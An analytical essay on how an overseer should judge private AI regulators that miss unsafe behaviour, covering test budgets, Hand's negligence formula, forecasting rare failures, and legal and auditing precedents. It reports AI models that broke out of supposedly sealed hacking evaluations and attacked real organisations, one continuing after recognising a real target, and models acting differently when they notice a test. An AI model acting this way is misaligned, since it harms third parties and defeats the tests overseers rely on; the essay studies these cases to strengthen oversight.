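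The model assumes no false alarms and a single scale that can rank every danger. The paper says these assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and reports that sensitivities were hard to extract from real evaluation reports. An overseer therefore could not yet use the model to calculate how late a particular regulator should have been. The model suggests that some lateness is normal, since even the strong and consistent tests were half a step behind.

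### Forecasting from near misses

A regulator can learn more from a small test by measuring how close each run came to going wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to do this. A chatbot might answer a dangerous request 1% of the time. A tester who tries the request once will probably record a refusal, but can estimate the rate by repeating it many times.

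The method starts by estimating this probability for every request in the test. It then takes the ten requests with the highest probabilities and looks at how the highest values grow as the number of requests increases. On a suitable scale they lie close to a straight line, which the tester can extend to a much larger number of requests. With probabilities p1, p2 and so on for the individual requests, the chance of at least one failure is

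1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn).

This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each request instead of the same q for all of them.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is impressive for a test one hundredth of the size, but a factor of ten is the difference between 5 deletions a day and 50. A worrying forecast would be a good reason to run more tests, but stopping because of a reassuring one would be unwise, particularly as the method underestimated the risk of the worst request about a third of the time.

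The method would be harder to use on the coding agent. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests. At 10 dollars a run, those million or more answers would cost at least 10 million dollars. In other experiments, they avoided most of this sampling by reading the model's probability of producing a particular harmful answer, but a regulator could do that only if the developer gave it access to those probabilities. They also suggest abandoning unpromising requests early and concentrating on the riskiest, which would suit a regulator with little money.

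Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to a thousand times as many requests as the test contained. Their method assumes that future requests resemble the test requests, so it would not help if every test took place in an empty folder but real use did not. They point out that the alternative of deliberately searching for inputs that make the system misbehave may find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

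### What tests cost and how long they take

The price of 10 dollars a run is hypothetical, and real prices vary widely. Kapoor and colleagues spent about 40,000 dollars on 21,730 runs, or less than 2 dollars each. At that price, 20,000 dollars would buy nearly 11,000 runs, and the chance of finding a 1-in-10,000 problem would rise from 18% to about 66%.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight standard sets of tasks at roughly $800 in fees to AI companies. Harder tasks and newer models can cost much more. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through a set of programming tasks that include images costs over $2,200 with the most expensive of three leading models. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one pass through GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and reasoning, at $2,829. It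 also reports an experiment in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how testers set up the agent.

Two regulators could therefore spend the same amount and run very different numbers of tests, so an overseer should not judge effort by spending alone. These prices also leave out most of the human work. Kapoor and colleagues say that before they built shared software for the job, setting up one set of tasks could take one person a week. Realistic workspaces full of old files would presumably take longer.

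Time is often scarcer than money. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. METR faced a similar problem on a smaller scale in 2024, when it tested OpenAI's o1 model with far fewer resources than its own example protocol called for. Bova, Di Stefano and Han note that METR called its results probable underestimates because it had little time to improve the software through which the model acted.

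A short deadline limits some parts of the work more than others. If each of the coding agent's tasks takes an hour, 2,000 tasks take 83 days on one machine but 20 hours on 100 machines. A regulator with five days could hardly blame the deadline for running too few tasks, but could more reasonably blame it for crude workspaces or for records that nobody had time to check.

### When a small budget is the fault

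A regulator will often be able to say truthfully that its budget was too small to find a fault. That leaves open whether it should have spent more. American negligence law has a well-known approach to this question, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

The case was about a barge full of flour that sank in New York harbour in January 1944. Workers from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines, and it broke loose and hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody knew that it was leaking. The court held the barge's owner partly responsible for the sinking, because an attendant on board would have noticed the leak and called for help. It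 did not blame the owner for the collision, because the workers would have ignored the attendant's advice about the lines.

The barge owner's position was similar to a private regulator's, because his attendant had not made the hole but was not there to detect it. The court also separated the damage that detection could have prevented from the damage that would have happened anyway, and a fair standard for AI regulators should do the same.

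Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault if B is less than P × L, the expected harm that the precautions would prevent. Hand offered the algebra only as an illustration and put no numbers into it. The Second Circuit held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being away.

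The numbers are easier to supply for the coding agent. Suppose the precaution is 3,000 extra runs costing $30,000, which brings the total to 5,000. Suppose also that there was a 5% chance before any testing that the agent had the flaw, and that finding the flaw would prevent all of the harm. The expected benefit of the extra runs is then 5% of the harm, multiplied by the increase in the chance of detection.

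| | 1-in-1,000 flaw | 1-in-10,000 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the regulator misses it | 10 million dollars | 1 million dollars |
| Chance of detection with 2,000 runs | 86.5% | 18.1% |
| Chance of detection with 5,000 runs | 99.3% | 39.3% |
| Expected harm prevented by the extra runs | About 64,000 dollars | About 10,600 dollars |
| Cost of the extra runs | 30,000 dollars | 30,000 dollars |

For the 1-in-1,000 flaw, the extra runs were worth more than twice their cost, so the regulator should have paid for them. Without them, the chance of detection was 86%, which was too low for a flaw that could do 10 million dollars of harm. The extra runs were not worth the money for the 1-in-10,000 flaw.

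The standard should compare cost with expected harm prevented for each part of the extra testing, as well as for the whole. For the 1-in-1,000 flaw, each run after about the first 3,900 costs more than the expected harm it prevents. The last 1,100 of the 5,000 runs would cost about $11,000 and prevent less than $7,000 of expected harm. So a regulator that stopped at 2,000 runs was at fault, but one that stopped at 4,000 was not, even if it missed the flaw.

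The same runs can also reveal several flaws at once, but a regulator that skipped required runs isn't necessarily culpable for every flaw they could have revealed. Suppose that after 2,000 clean runs, the regulator should have done 3,000 more because of the 1-in-1,000 flaw. Those runs would have found that flaw 95% of the time, but the 1-in-10,000 flaw only about 26% of the time, which is too seldom to make the regulator culpable for missing it.

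This calculation depends heavily on guesses about the initial chance of the flaw and the harm it would cause. If the initial chance of the 1-in-1,000 flaw had been 2% instead of 5%, the extra runs would have prevented about 26,000 dollars of expected harm, and the regulator would not have been obliged to do them. Records of similar agents might support an estimate, but for a new kind of system there may be no good reason to prefer 5% to 2%. Some harms, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, are so large that almost any affordable test would seem justified, so the calculation is little help in deciding when a regulator may stop testing.

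The burden of testing can include more than the price of the runs. A delayed release may deprive users of something useful, and false alarms take time to investigate. Testing can also cause harm. Axios reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. A regulator that tests dangerous abilities may need expensive containment, and running fewer tests will sometimes be safer.

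### Who answers for the developer's limits

The developer may have refused to pay for more than 2,000 runs, or given the regulator only five days. The regulator would have had to pay the other $30,000 itself, which might be more than its whole profit on the contract. It seems unfair to blame the regulator alone for the limited testing, especially when the developer was going to earn money from the agent and could easily have paid.

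But the regulator could still have declined to approve the agent, or stated in its report that the test could not rule out as many as 75 deletions a day. Adding that sentence would have taken almost no effort, so leaving it out is very hard to excuse under Hand's test. METR's warning about its o1 results shows that evaluators can be frank about their limits, at least when their licence and fee do not depend on giving a clear approval.

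A reasonable rule would be to judge a regulator that gives an unqualified approval by what it could have detected with a reasonable budget, whatever budget it actually had. If the regulator accepted too little money or time and did not disclose this, the developer's limits should not excuse it. If it disclosed the limits and what they prevented it from finding, most of the responsibility should pass to the developer that imposed them. The overseer should bear some if it read the warning and allowed the release anyway.

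Disclosure would not stop developers from choosing a lenient regulator, so a careful one might still lose business for being honest. The overseer could prevent this by setting a minimum standard for all regulators, such as a 95% chance of finding any deletion problem that occurs in at least 1 in 1,000 realistic tasks. Meeting that standard would take about 3,000 runs, or $30,000 at $10 a run. A regulator with cheaper or better-designed tests could meet it for less.

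Responsibility can also be shared. In the barge case, the court divided the cost of the sinking equally among the barge's owner, the tug's owner and the company that chartered the tug. If a developer withholds 30,000 dollars that would have paid for a worthwhile test, and its regulator approves the agent without mentioning it, there is a good case for making both pay.

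## What could have been known at the time of the test

Even a regulator with an unlimited budget could miss a fault if nobody had yet invented a test that would reveal it. Six months later, when the test exists and the harm has happened, the fault may look easy to find. To judge the regulator fairly, the overseer has to work out what the regulator could have known when it approved the system.

### Three kinds of knowledge

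The overseer needs to separate evidence the regulator already held, methods that were available in the field, and methods that somebody discovered later.

Suppose one of the coding agent's 2,000 test records shows a deletion that the automatic grader overlooked. The regulator held proof of the fault when it approved the agent, even if nobody had read it. A fair standard should count such evidence from the day the regulator receives it, plus a reasonable time for reading. Searching 2,000 records for commands that delete files takes minutes, so the regulator should do that before approval. The reasonable time is longer for a subtle security hole in the agent's code, which might take an expert a day per record to spot.

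Evidence that only the developer holds needs separate treatment. If early users had complained about deletions and the developer had not disclosed the complaints, the regulator could not have read them. But a regulator that never asked for complaints has a weaker excuse than one that asked and got a false answer.

Suppose the records show no deletions because the agent deletes data only in workspaces cluttered with months of old files. If researchers had published a way to generate such workspaces a year before the test, the regulator should have known about it. If they published it three weeks before, whether the regulator should have used it depends on how much work it takes to adopt. A regulator can try a new prompt in an afternoon, but it could not finish two months of software development in three weeks. Regulators should therefore be held to a method only once they have had a realistic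 amount of time since its publication to put it into use. The overseer could make this rule predictable by publishing a dated list of methods with a deadline for each, although some regulators would then use only the listed methods.

If researchers invent the cluttered workspaces two months after the approval, that should not count against the regulator. Testing a stored copy of the approved version in those workspaces could still prove that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour, but not that it was at fault.

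The categories overlap when a better grader is released after the approval and finds a deletion in the old records. The regulator had the evidence at the time of the approval but no practical way to read it. It seems fair to excuse the approval but expect the regulator to reread its records once the new grader is available.

Even a well-informed reviewer sometimes cannot settle what was true at an earlier date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looks back at the models Anthropic had on 15 July, using extensive private data from the company. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. That judgement does not show that a regulator should have detected a crossing, and a regulator without METR's access would have had even less evidence.

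### The EU's state-of-knowledge defence

European law has a similar problem with defective products. Under a 1985 directive, a producer must compensate people whom its product injures, even if it was not careless. It escapes if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge, when it put the product into circulation, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. (A 2024 directive replaces this one for products marketed after 9 December 2026.)

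In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice considered how much knowledge the defence covers. The United Kingdom had written its own version, which depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission objected that this turned strict liability into ordinary negligence, since a producer could escape liability by showing it had taken the industry's usual precautions. The court dismissed the complaint, largely because the Commission had not shown that British courts would read the words that way.

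But the court also held that the knowledge relevant to the defence includes the most advanced in existence, whatever the customs of the producer's own industry, and that the law presumes the producer was informed of it. Knowledge counts only if it was accessible when the product went into circulation. The court admitted that "accessible" would be difficult to interpret and left the question to national courts.

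A private AI regulator would clearly have access to a published paper but not to a method that a rival kept secret. A technique found only in a long thread on a specialist forum would be harder to classify. An overseer could reasonably ask whether someone who followed the field for a living would have come across it.

Several features of the defence suit inspectors as well as makers. It applies as of a fixed date, it does not depend on what the defendant happened to know, and common practice in the industry is not an excuse. An AI regulator that ignored a useful method from drug safety or antivirus research could not defend itself on the grounds that its competitors had ignored it too.

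The directive's strictness suits inspectors less well than producers. The directive divides the risk of injury between producers and the people their products injure, so even a careful producer may have to pay. A private regulator did not build the coding agent and does not profit from selling it. Financial penalties are meant to encourage the regulator to test carefully, and penalizing it for missing something no careful tester would have found cannot do that.

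The defence also takes no account of cost. Existing methods can find a 1-in-10,000 deletion if there is enough money for many ordinary runs. Read literally, the defence would fail for almost every rare fault, including those for which the extra testing would have cost more than the harm it prevented.

It could still work as a first filter for inspectors. The overseer should clear the regulator if nobody could have discovered the fault with the knowledge accessible at the time. Otherwise, the overseer still has to ask what a regulator would have found on a reasonable budget and what a competent one would have done with it. The British wording is closer to what this second stage needs because it refers to what similar producers might be expected to discover.

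### How an approved system becomes more dangerous

An AI system can become more dangerous even if its developer does nothing. Users write better prompts, connect the system to new tools or put it in a better scaffold, the software that lets a model take actions and manages its progress through a task. Some customers train it further on their own data. The developer may also replace the approved version with an update.

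These changes raise different questions about what the regulator could have known. Suppose a customer connects the coding agent to its backup storage, and a careless cleanup that would once have deleted a folder now deletes the backups. The regulator should have tested the agent with such a connection if they were common on the day of the test, but it could not have done so if the storage company released the connection two months later.

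Training an agent further produces a new version of it. A customer might train the agent on the habits of engineers who delete temporary files without asking, and the agent might learn to delete other things too. The version the regulator approved did not have this fault. But the regulator could have foreseen that customers would retrain the agent, and it should at least have said that its approval did not cover retrained versions.

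*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published techniques for improving a model after its original training. For each technique, it estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to give the same benefit. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so a customer could fine-tune a model that cost 100 million dollars to train for less than a million. The paper ran no experiments of its own, and its examples are now old. But it was published in December 2023, and any regulator testing a model since then could have foreseen that the model might be improved after approval.

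Elicitation during the test matters for the same reason. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on certain tasks for AI agents, results varied much more with elicitation than with model version. A regulator that tested the newest version with a crude scaffold might therefore understate the danger more than a regulator that tested the previous version properly.

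More recent measurements also suggest that ordinary tests understate what a system can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) let models use more text to think and work, condensed their earlier work when it grew too long, and allowed them to resubmit answers. It treats its results as a conservative lower bound on what such extra effort can achieve, because it used one scaffold and avoided elaborate strategies. The benefit depended on the task, and scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, rose only weakly. The mathematics results rested on only twelve problems. An overseer therefore cannot correct for weak elicitation by multiplying a regulator's score by a standard factor.

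The format of the questions can also mislead. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) predicts that multiple-choice tests will misjudge the real risk from a system's knowledge of biological weapons or hacking. This prediction extrapolates from experiments on less dangerous subjects, so blaming a regulator for having used multiple-choice questions in 2025 would be harsh, though less so if somebody had since confirmed the prediction.

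No regulator can try every available method, so it needs a way to choose. In a safety framework quoted and graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one company says that elicitation effort should reflect the resources of the people who might misuse the system. The graders gave the company 75% on this point and asked for more detail about those resources. The principle would work for regulators too. A test of whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon should include fine-tuning and months of patient prompting, because a serious attacker might use both. The coding agent's regulator mainly needs to test it with the tools, cluttered folders and vague instructions of ordinary users.

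OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* found that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, which can make them look worse as well as better. A fault may therefore be detectable in a realistic workspace but not in an artificial one, even when the task is the same. The diesel cars with test-detecting software had the same kind of fault. It would be unfair to require a test that no system could recognise, since nobody knows how to build one. The overseer can instead ask whether the regulator used the most realistic methods available at the time and checked for signs that the system had noticed the test. OpenAI also warns that a setting one generation of models takes for real may look artificial to the next. A regulator that reuses last year's workspaces might therefore have a worse test than it did last year.

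### The 2026 security evaluations

A series of failures in 2026 involving Irregular, an Israeli company that AI developers hire to test how well their models can hack, raised the question of when a tester should have noticed evidence that already existed. In some of Irregular's tests, models meant to be sealed off had access to the internet, and a few broke into the systems of real organisations. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw.

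Irregular is not a licensed regulator, and the open connection was a fault in the test. But the tests also recorded unsafe behaviour by the models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that one model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real system and continued the attack. A regulator would want to know that before approving the model, and the information was in the test records.

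The dates below come from first-hand accounts by Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) and from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The last row covers a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave the models internet access.

| Test | When it happened | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular, first three incidents | April 2026 at the earliest | Anthropic, on 24 July |
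| Anthropic's models at Irregular, fourth incident | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | OpenAI gave no date | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July |
| OpenAI's and another developer's models at the UK AI Security Institute | Test began on 25 July | The institute, on 28 July |

Anthropic held transcripts of the runs, and both companies had records they could have checked. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic says neither company knew before then that the connection was open. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later, and Meta also learned of its case from Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing.

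Neither Anthropic's July account nor Irregular's says whose job it was to check the records. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies for the open connection, and says that both could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) admits that Anthropic had neglected evaluations in its monitoring, particularly those run by outside companies, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample could easily have missed these incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic examined. A random tenth of the runs would have had slightly less than an even chance of including any of the six.

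Irregular has a reasonable case that the evidence was hard to find. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run and often after hundreds of steps. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation of thousands of runs. The logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity because the model has been asked to hack, so ordinary monitoring software flags nearly everything.

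This defence is weak because nobody had to read every record and judge whether the model had behaved well. In a sealed environment, any contact with the outside world is a sign of trouble, and software can search for it. Once Anthropic started searching for internet access, it found three incidents by the next day. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days into its test, even though the models there were allowed on the internet. Bloomberg reports that Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, blamed human error and time pressure and called the fix "very straightforward".

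Finding every incident was harder. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, which the company came across in August while collecting material for METR. It then ran a simple scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A regulator could fairly have been expected to run the simple scan on its own few thousand transcripts before an approval, but not to search 481 million.

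The companies' mistaken belief that the environment was sealed explains why nobody looked, but it should not excuse a regulator. The belief was about the regulator's own equipment, and a check before the test would have corrected it. The state-of-knowledge defence would fail because testers have long known how to tell whether a computer is online.

It also matters whether anybody had given a warning. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, listed this among the questions the company had not fully answered. A specific warning in April would have turned a routine check into an urgent one. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, critics said Irregular's own account left key questions unanswered, and the account does not give the total number of incidents. Irregular traces the problem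 to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. An overseer would need to resolve this discrepancy before deciding how many records Irregular should have checked.

The verdict on a similar failure would now depend partly on when it happened. At the end of August, Anthropic published a list of practices for outside testers, which includes verifying before every evaluation that the environment is isolated and monitoring the model's activity as it runs. These practices require no new science, but a tester who left the connection open in January, unlike one who did so in October, could at least say that the industry had not yet seen models get out of a test environment and attack third parties.

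### Whether the duty ends at approval

If the overseer judges an approval by what the regulator could have known at the time, the regulator might seem to have no duty to monitor the system afterwards. This view has some merit, because the developer paid for a test of one version, the regulator may no longer have access to the system, and a duty with no end would be hard to price. The 1985 directive likewise ties the producer's defence to the time when the product went into circulation.

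But an approval is more like a permit than a sale, because people go on relying on it while the system and the available tests change. A private regulator is also supposed to keep monitoring its customers, so it would be odd if it could read a paper describing a serious fault in the coding agent and do nothing because it had already signed the approval.

A sensible rule would separate the two duties. The overseer would judge the approval by what could have been known that day, regardless of what happened later. If the regulator then learned something important, it would have a new duty to act, and the overseer would judge its response by what it knew at that point. In the coding agent case, the first complaint about a deleted folder might not justify much action, but thirty similar complaints in a week would, even if the original approval was faultless.

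Updates are the easiest case. The approval should name the version it covers, and the developer should have to report any material change. If the developer doesn't report a change, the regulator has a good excuse for missing unsafe behaviour that the change causes. A regulator that is told of the change and allows the update without testing it has in effect given a second approval without evidence.

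New test methods are harder to deal with, because retesting every system with each one would be too expensive. Suppose a regulator has approved 30 systems and researchers publish ten relevant methods a year. Running 2,000 tasks on every system for every method would cost 6 million dollars a year at 10 dollars a run. Starting with 100 well-chosen runs instead would cost 300,000 dollars, and the regulator could spend more on the systems where those runs found something worrying. Approval fees would have to cover this work, or the overseer would have to accept approvals that expire after a few months.

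The regulator should also act when it discovers that its own test was faulty. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator that finds a configuration error three months later can tell a customer if that customer's runs were affected. The evaluator can do this only if it recorded which version of the test it ran and with what settings. Keeping such a record takes little effort, and a regulator that cannot say which approvals depended on a broken test should have to treat all of them as doubtful. Irregular recommends checking an evaluation again before each run. In one of its tests, the invented name of a target company matched a real website that its initial review had missed. A name that is unused during the first review may also be taken before a later run.

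This is more complicated when a developer changes regulators. Suppose the coding agent's developer moves to a rival regulator in month three, and a method that would expose the deletions appears in month five. The new regulator should retest the agent, because it has access to it. The old regulator has only its 2,000 records, but one of them may show a deletion that nobody could recognise before. It should reread them and pass on what it finds, even though it is no longer being paid and the findings may embarrass it.

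## What a competent regulator would have done

A careful regulator may not run a test even if it is affordable and well known. If the coding agent's regulator left out such a test, the overseer has to decide whether that was a fault. To decide, it needs an idea of how another regulator would have done the same job.

### Three tests of responsibility

The overseer could hold a regulator responsible for every miss, only for misses a competent regulator would have avoided, or only for breaking a set procedure.

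Holding a regulator responsible for every miss is the easiest standard to enforce. The overseer has to prove only that the fault was present and that the regulator did not find it, so nobody needs to argue about workspaces or graders. The rule also makes sense if regulators understand their own tests much better than the overseer does, because it gives them a reason to fix weaknesses that no outsider would have noticed.

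Bova and colleagues use this rule in their equations, and it can work well for faults that competent testing nearly always finds. A test of 2,000 realistic tasks misses the 1-in-1,000 fault only 14% of the time, compared with 90% for a careless test that puts 1,900 of the tasks in empty folders. If every agent had this fault and every miss came to light, the earlier formula for an overseer that makes mistakes would put the minimum payment at about 1.3 times the extra cost of competent testing, not much more than under a perfect standard.

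The rule stops working for rarer faults, because regulators would lose the payment almost regardless of how well they worked. At 1 deletion in 10,000 tasks, the realistic test misses the fault 82% of the time and the careless one 99% of the time, and the minimum payment rises to about 5.8 times the extra cost.

A set procedure avoids this problem, because a regulator knows what it must do and what that will cost before it signs a contract. The overseer can check compliance cheaply, and small firms can afford to join the market. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard of this kind for developers of generative AI. It requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The system must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

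A required testing procedure covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and it gives a regulator no reason to investigate further when something looks wrong. A regulator could satisfy a rule requiring 2,000 coding tasks even if it ran 1,900 of them in empty folders. If the overseer required files in every folder, the regulator could use blank ones. A developer that knows the required tests can also train its system to pass them.

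The remaining option is to compare the regulator with a competent one. This bases blame on what the regulator could control, but the overseer has to work out what a competent regulator would have done, and experts on each side will probably disagree about that. Even a careful regulator cannot be certain beforehand that it will be cleared.

The table applies all three tests to regulators that missed the 1-in-1,000 fault. It assumes a procedure that requires 2,000 tasks, and keeps the earlier figures for the harm, the initial chance of the fault and the effect of nearly full disks and vague instructions.

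| What the regulator did | Chance of finding the fault | Every miss | Competent regulator | Set procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 realistic tasks, carefully graded | 98% | Responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible |
| 2,000 tasks, 1,900 of them in empty folders | 10% | Responsible | Responsible | Not responsible |
| 700 tasks on nearly full disks with vague instructions | 99.9% | Responsible | Not responsible | Responsible |
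| 4,000 realistic tasks, with a deletion in a record nobody read | Already recorded | Responsible | Responsible | Not responsible |

If we judged by the procedure, we would blame only the regulator that ran the best and cheapest test. That seems a good reason to prefer the comparison with a competent regulator, even though it takes more work. Procedures are still useful for steps that no competent regulator would skip, such as keeping the test records or checking that a sealed environment really is sealed.

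### Which regulator to compare with

"Competent" could mean as good as the average regulator, as good as the best, or just good enough to deserve a licence.

An average means little when there are very few regulators. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a Connecticut law passed in spring 2026 allows the state to approve up to five private verifiers in a pilot scheme. Suppose five regulators have a 90%, 30%, 30%, 25% and 25% chance of finding a particular fault. The average is 40%, so four of the five are below it. If the best one goes out of business, the average falls to 27.5%, and the two with a 30% chance become better than average without improving.

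Using the best regulator as the standard would push the others to catch up. But the best one may have spent ten times as much, or may rely on a secret method, which the state-of-knowledge defence would exclude. Every other regulator would also be at fault for missing anything the best one would have found, however good it was.

The most workable comparison is with a minimally competent regulator, meaning the weakest one that a well-informed overseer would still license. This standard doesn't depend on what the existing firms do, so if all five fall below it, all five are at fault.

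The minimum level of competence should be higher for some dangers than for others. In Hadfield and Clark's biological weapons example, a regulator that didn't know the published attacks would fall below the minimum. Nobody is attacking the coding agent, so its regulator could meet the minimum with more ordinary skills, such as knowing how programmers organise their files. A regulator that advertises itself as a specialist should be held to that higher standard, because people chose it or trusted its approval for that reason.

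The competent regulator used for comparison should have the same access to the system as the real one had. Some faults can be found only by examining the model's internal workings, so it would be unfair to blame a regulator for missing them if it could only send the model tasks and read the answers. But the comparison should also include any access the real regulator had a right to and didn't use. Otherwise a regulator could avoid blame by asking for as little access as possible.

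If the developer refuses access, a competent regulator should take the refusal into account. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of the leading AI companies. They say auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as auditors already do in other fields. For the coding agent, the regulator might refuse approval until the developer provides a realistic workspace.

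### Why common practice proves little

A regulator blamed for missing unsafe behaviour will often reply that its rivals test in the same way. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey because their crews, who had no working radios, missed weather warnings that would have led them to seek shelter. Tug companies did not generally supply radios at the time, but Hand held the tugs' owners responsible. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts must have the last word on which precautions are necessary.

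English medical law gave professional practice more weight. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy because the hospital had given him no muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether the benefits of relaxants outweighed their risks. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, and the hospital won. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that a court can reject the doctors' opinion if it has no logical basis, although the Lords expected this to be rare.

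*Bolam* rests on the sound idea that when experts honestly disagree, a judge who picks a side after the injury is unlikely to improve matters. An overseer should accept that one competent regulator might prefer many simple tasks and another might prefer fewer elaborate ones. But doctors in 1957 could draw on thousands of colleagues and many years of experience with patients. If there are five AI regulators, two friendly ones might count as a responsible body of opinion, and all five would benefit from a lenient standard.

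*Bolitho* is the more useful case for AI. Suppose every regulator testified that it tests coding agents in empty folders. The overseer could ask how such a test would reveal a habit of deleting data when there is no data to delete, and the regulators could not answer by saying that they all test this way.

Common practice is also hard to establish. Brundage and colleagues report that companies usually hire evaluators under confidential contracts, that published accounts often leave out the methods, and that most evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has. A regulator that followed common practice might be testing very little.

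Two examples from 2026 suggest how unsettled the field is. METR published three widely different estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. If one experienced evaluator can reach three different answers about one model, a regulator should not be at fault merely because its answer differs from a rival's. OpenAI found that a standard set of coding problems contained many defective tests. Developers and evaluators across the industry had relied on scores from those problems, so their shared reliance was not good evidence that the scores were right.

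Common practice has some value as evidence. If four of the five regulators already compare an agent's files before and after each task, the fifth can hardly claim that the check is impractical. Common practice is therefore better evidence against a regulator that does less than its rivals than for one that does the same.

### Reasonable assurance and Colonial Bank

Financial auditors have spent much longer arguing about what they should have detected. They offer "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no errors or frauds large enough to matter to the people relying on them. This means a high level of confidence, but not a guarantee. For some work they offer only "limited assurance", which requires less checking and supports a weaker conclusion.

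Brundage and colleagues mention the persistent "expectations gap" between the public, who believe that an audit rules out fraud, and auditors, who take a more modest view of their job. An AI regulator will face the same gap if the public takes its approval to mean that a system is safe.

The collapse of Colonial Bank raised the question of how little an auditor can be expected to do. Colonial, based in Alabama, failed in August 2009. Its largest customer, the mortgage lender Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, had been defrauding it for years, and the bank had counted worthless or nonexistent mortgages among its assets. Its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), missed the fraud. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures bank deposits, took over the bank and sued PwC.

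PwC failed to do a simple check. According to the law firm Constantine Cannon, it would have uncovered the fraud at the start if it had pulled individual mortgage documents to see whether the loans had real collateral. PwC had also assigned a college intern to audit a $589 million account.

In December 2017, Judge Barbara Rothstein found PwC liable for professional negligence, writing that it "did not design its audits to detect fraud" (quoted in Going Concern's *PwC Settles with FDIC for $335 Million Over Colonial Bank's Epic Collapse*). The fault was therefore in how PwC planned the audits. An auditor that thoroughly examines the paperwork it receives may still have almost no chance of catching a forger if it never asks whether someone could have forged that paperwork.

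PwC had a serious defence, because people at the bank had deceived its auditors. ACCA (2018), a professional body for accountants, notes that the judge still found PwC negligent. That seems right, since a fraud check is useful only if it can work against people who lie. However, Legal Newsline's *Judge finds PwC liable to FDIC* reports that Judge Rothstein barred the bank and its holding company from recovering money because they were complicit. An overseer could likewise ignore complaints from an AI developer that had misled its regulator, and still ask whether the regulator should have detected the lie.

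PwC was not alone in missing the fraud. According to an article on the website of the law firm Bartlit Beck, state and federal banking regulators also missed it, as did a second accounting firm that ran the bank's internal audits and a third that the bank hired to investigate after becoming suspicious of Taylor, Bean & Whitaker. Competent people might still have been able to find the fraud. Those who missed it had different jobs and different access, and if none of them pulled the mortgage documents either, their failures are not evidence of how well that check would have worked.

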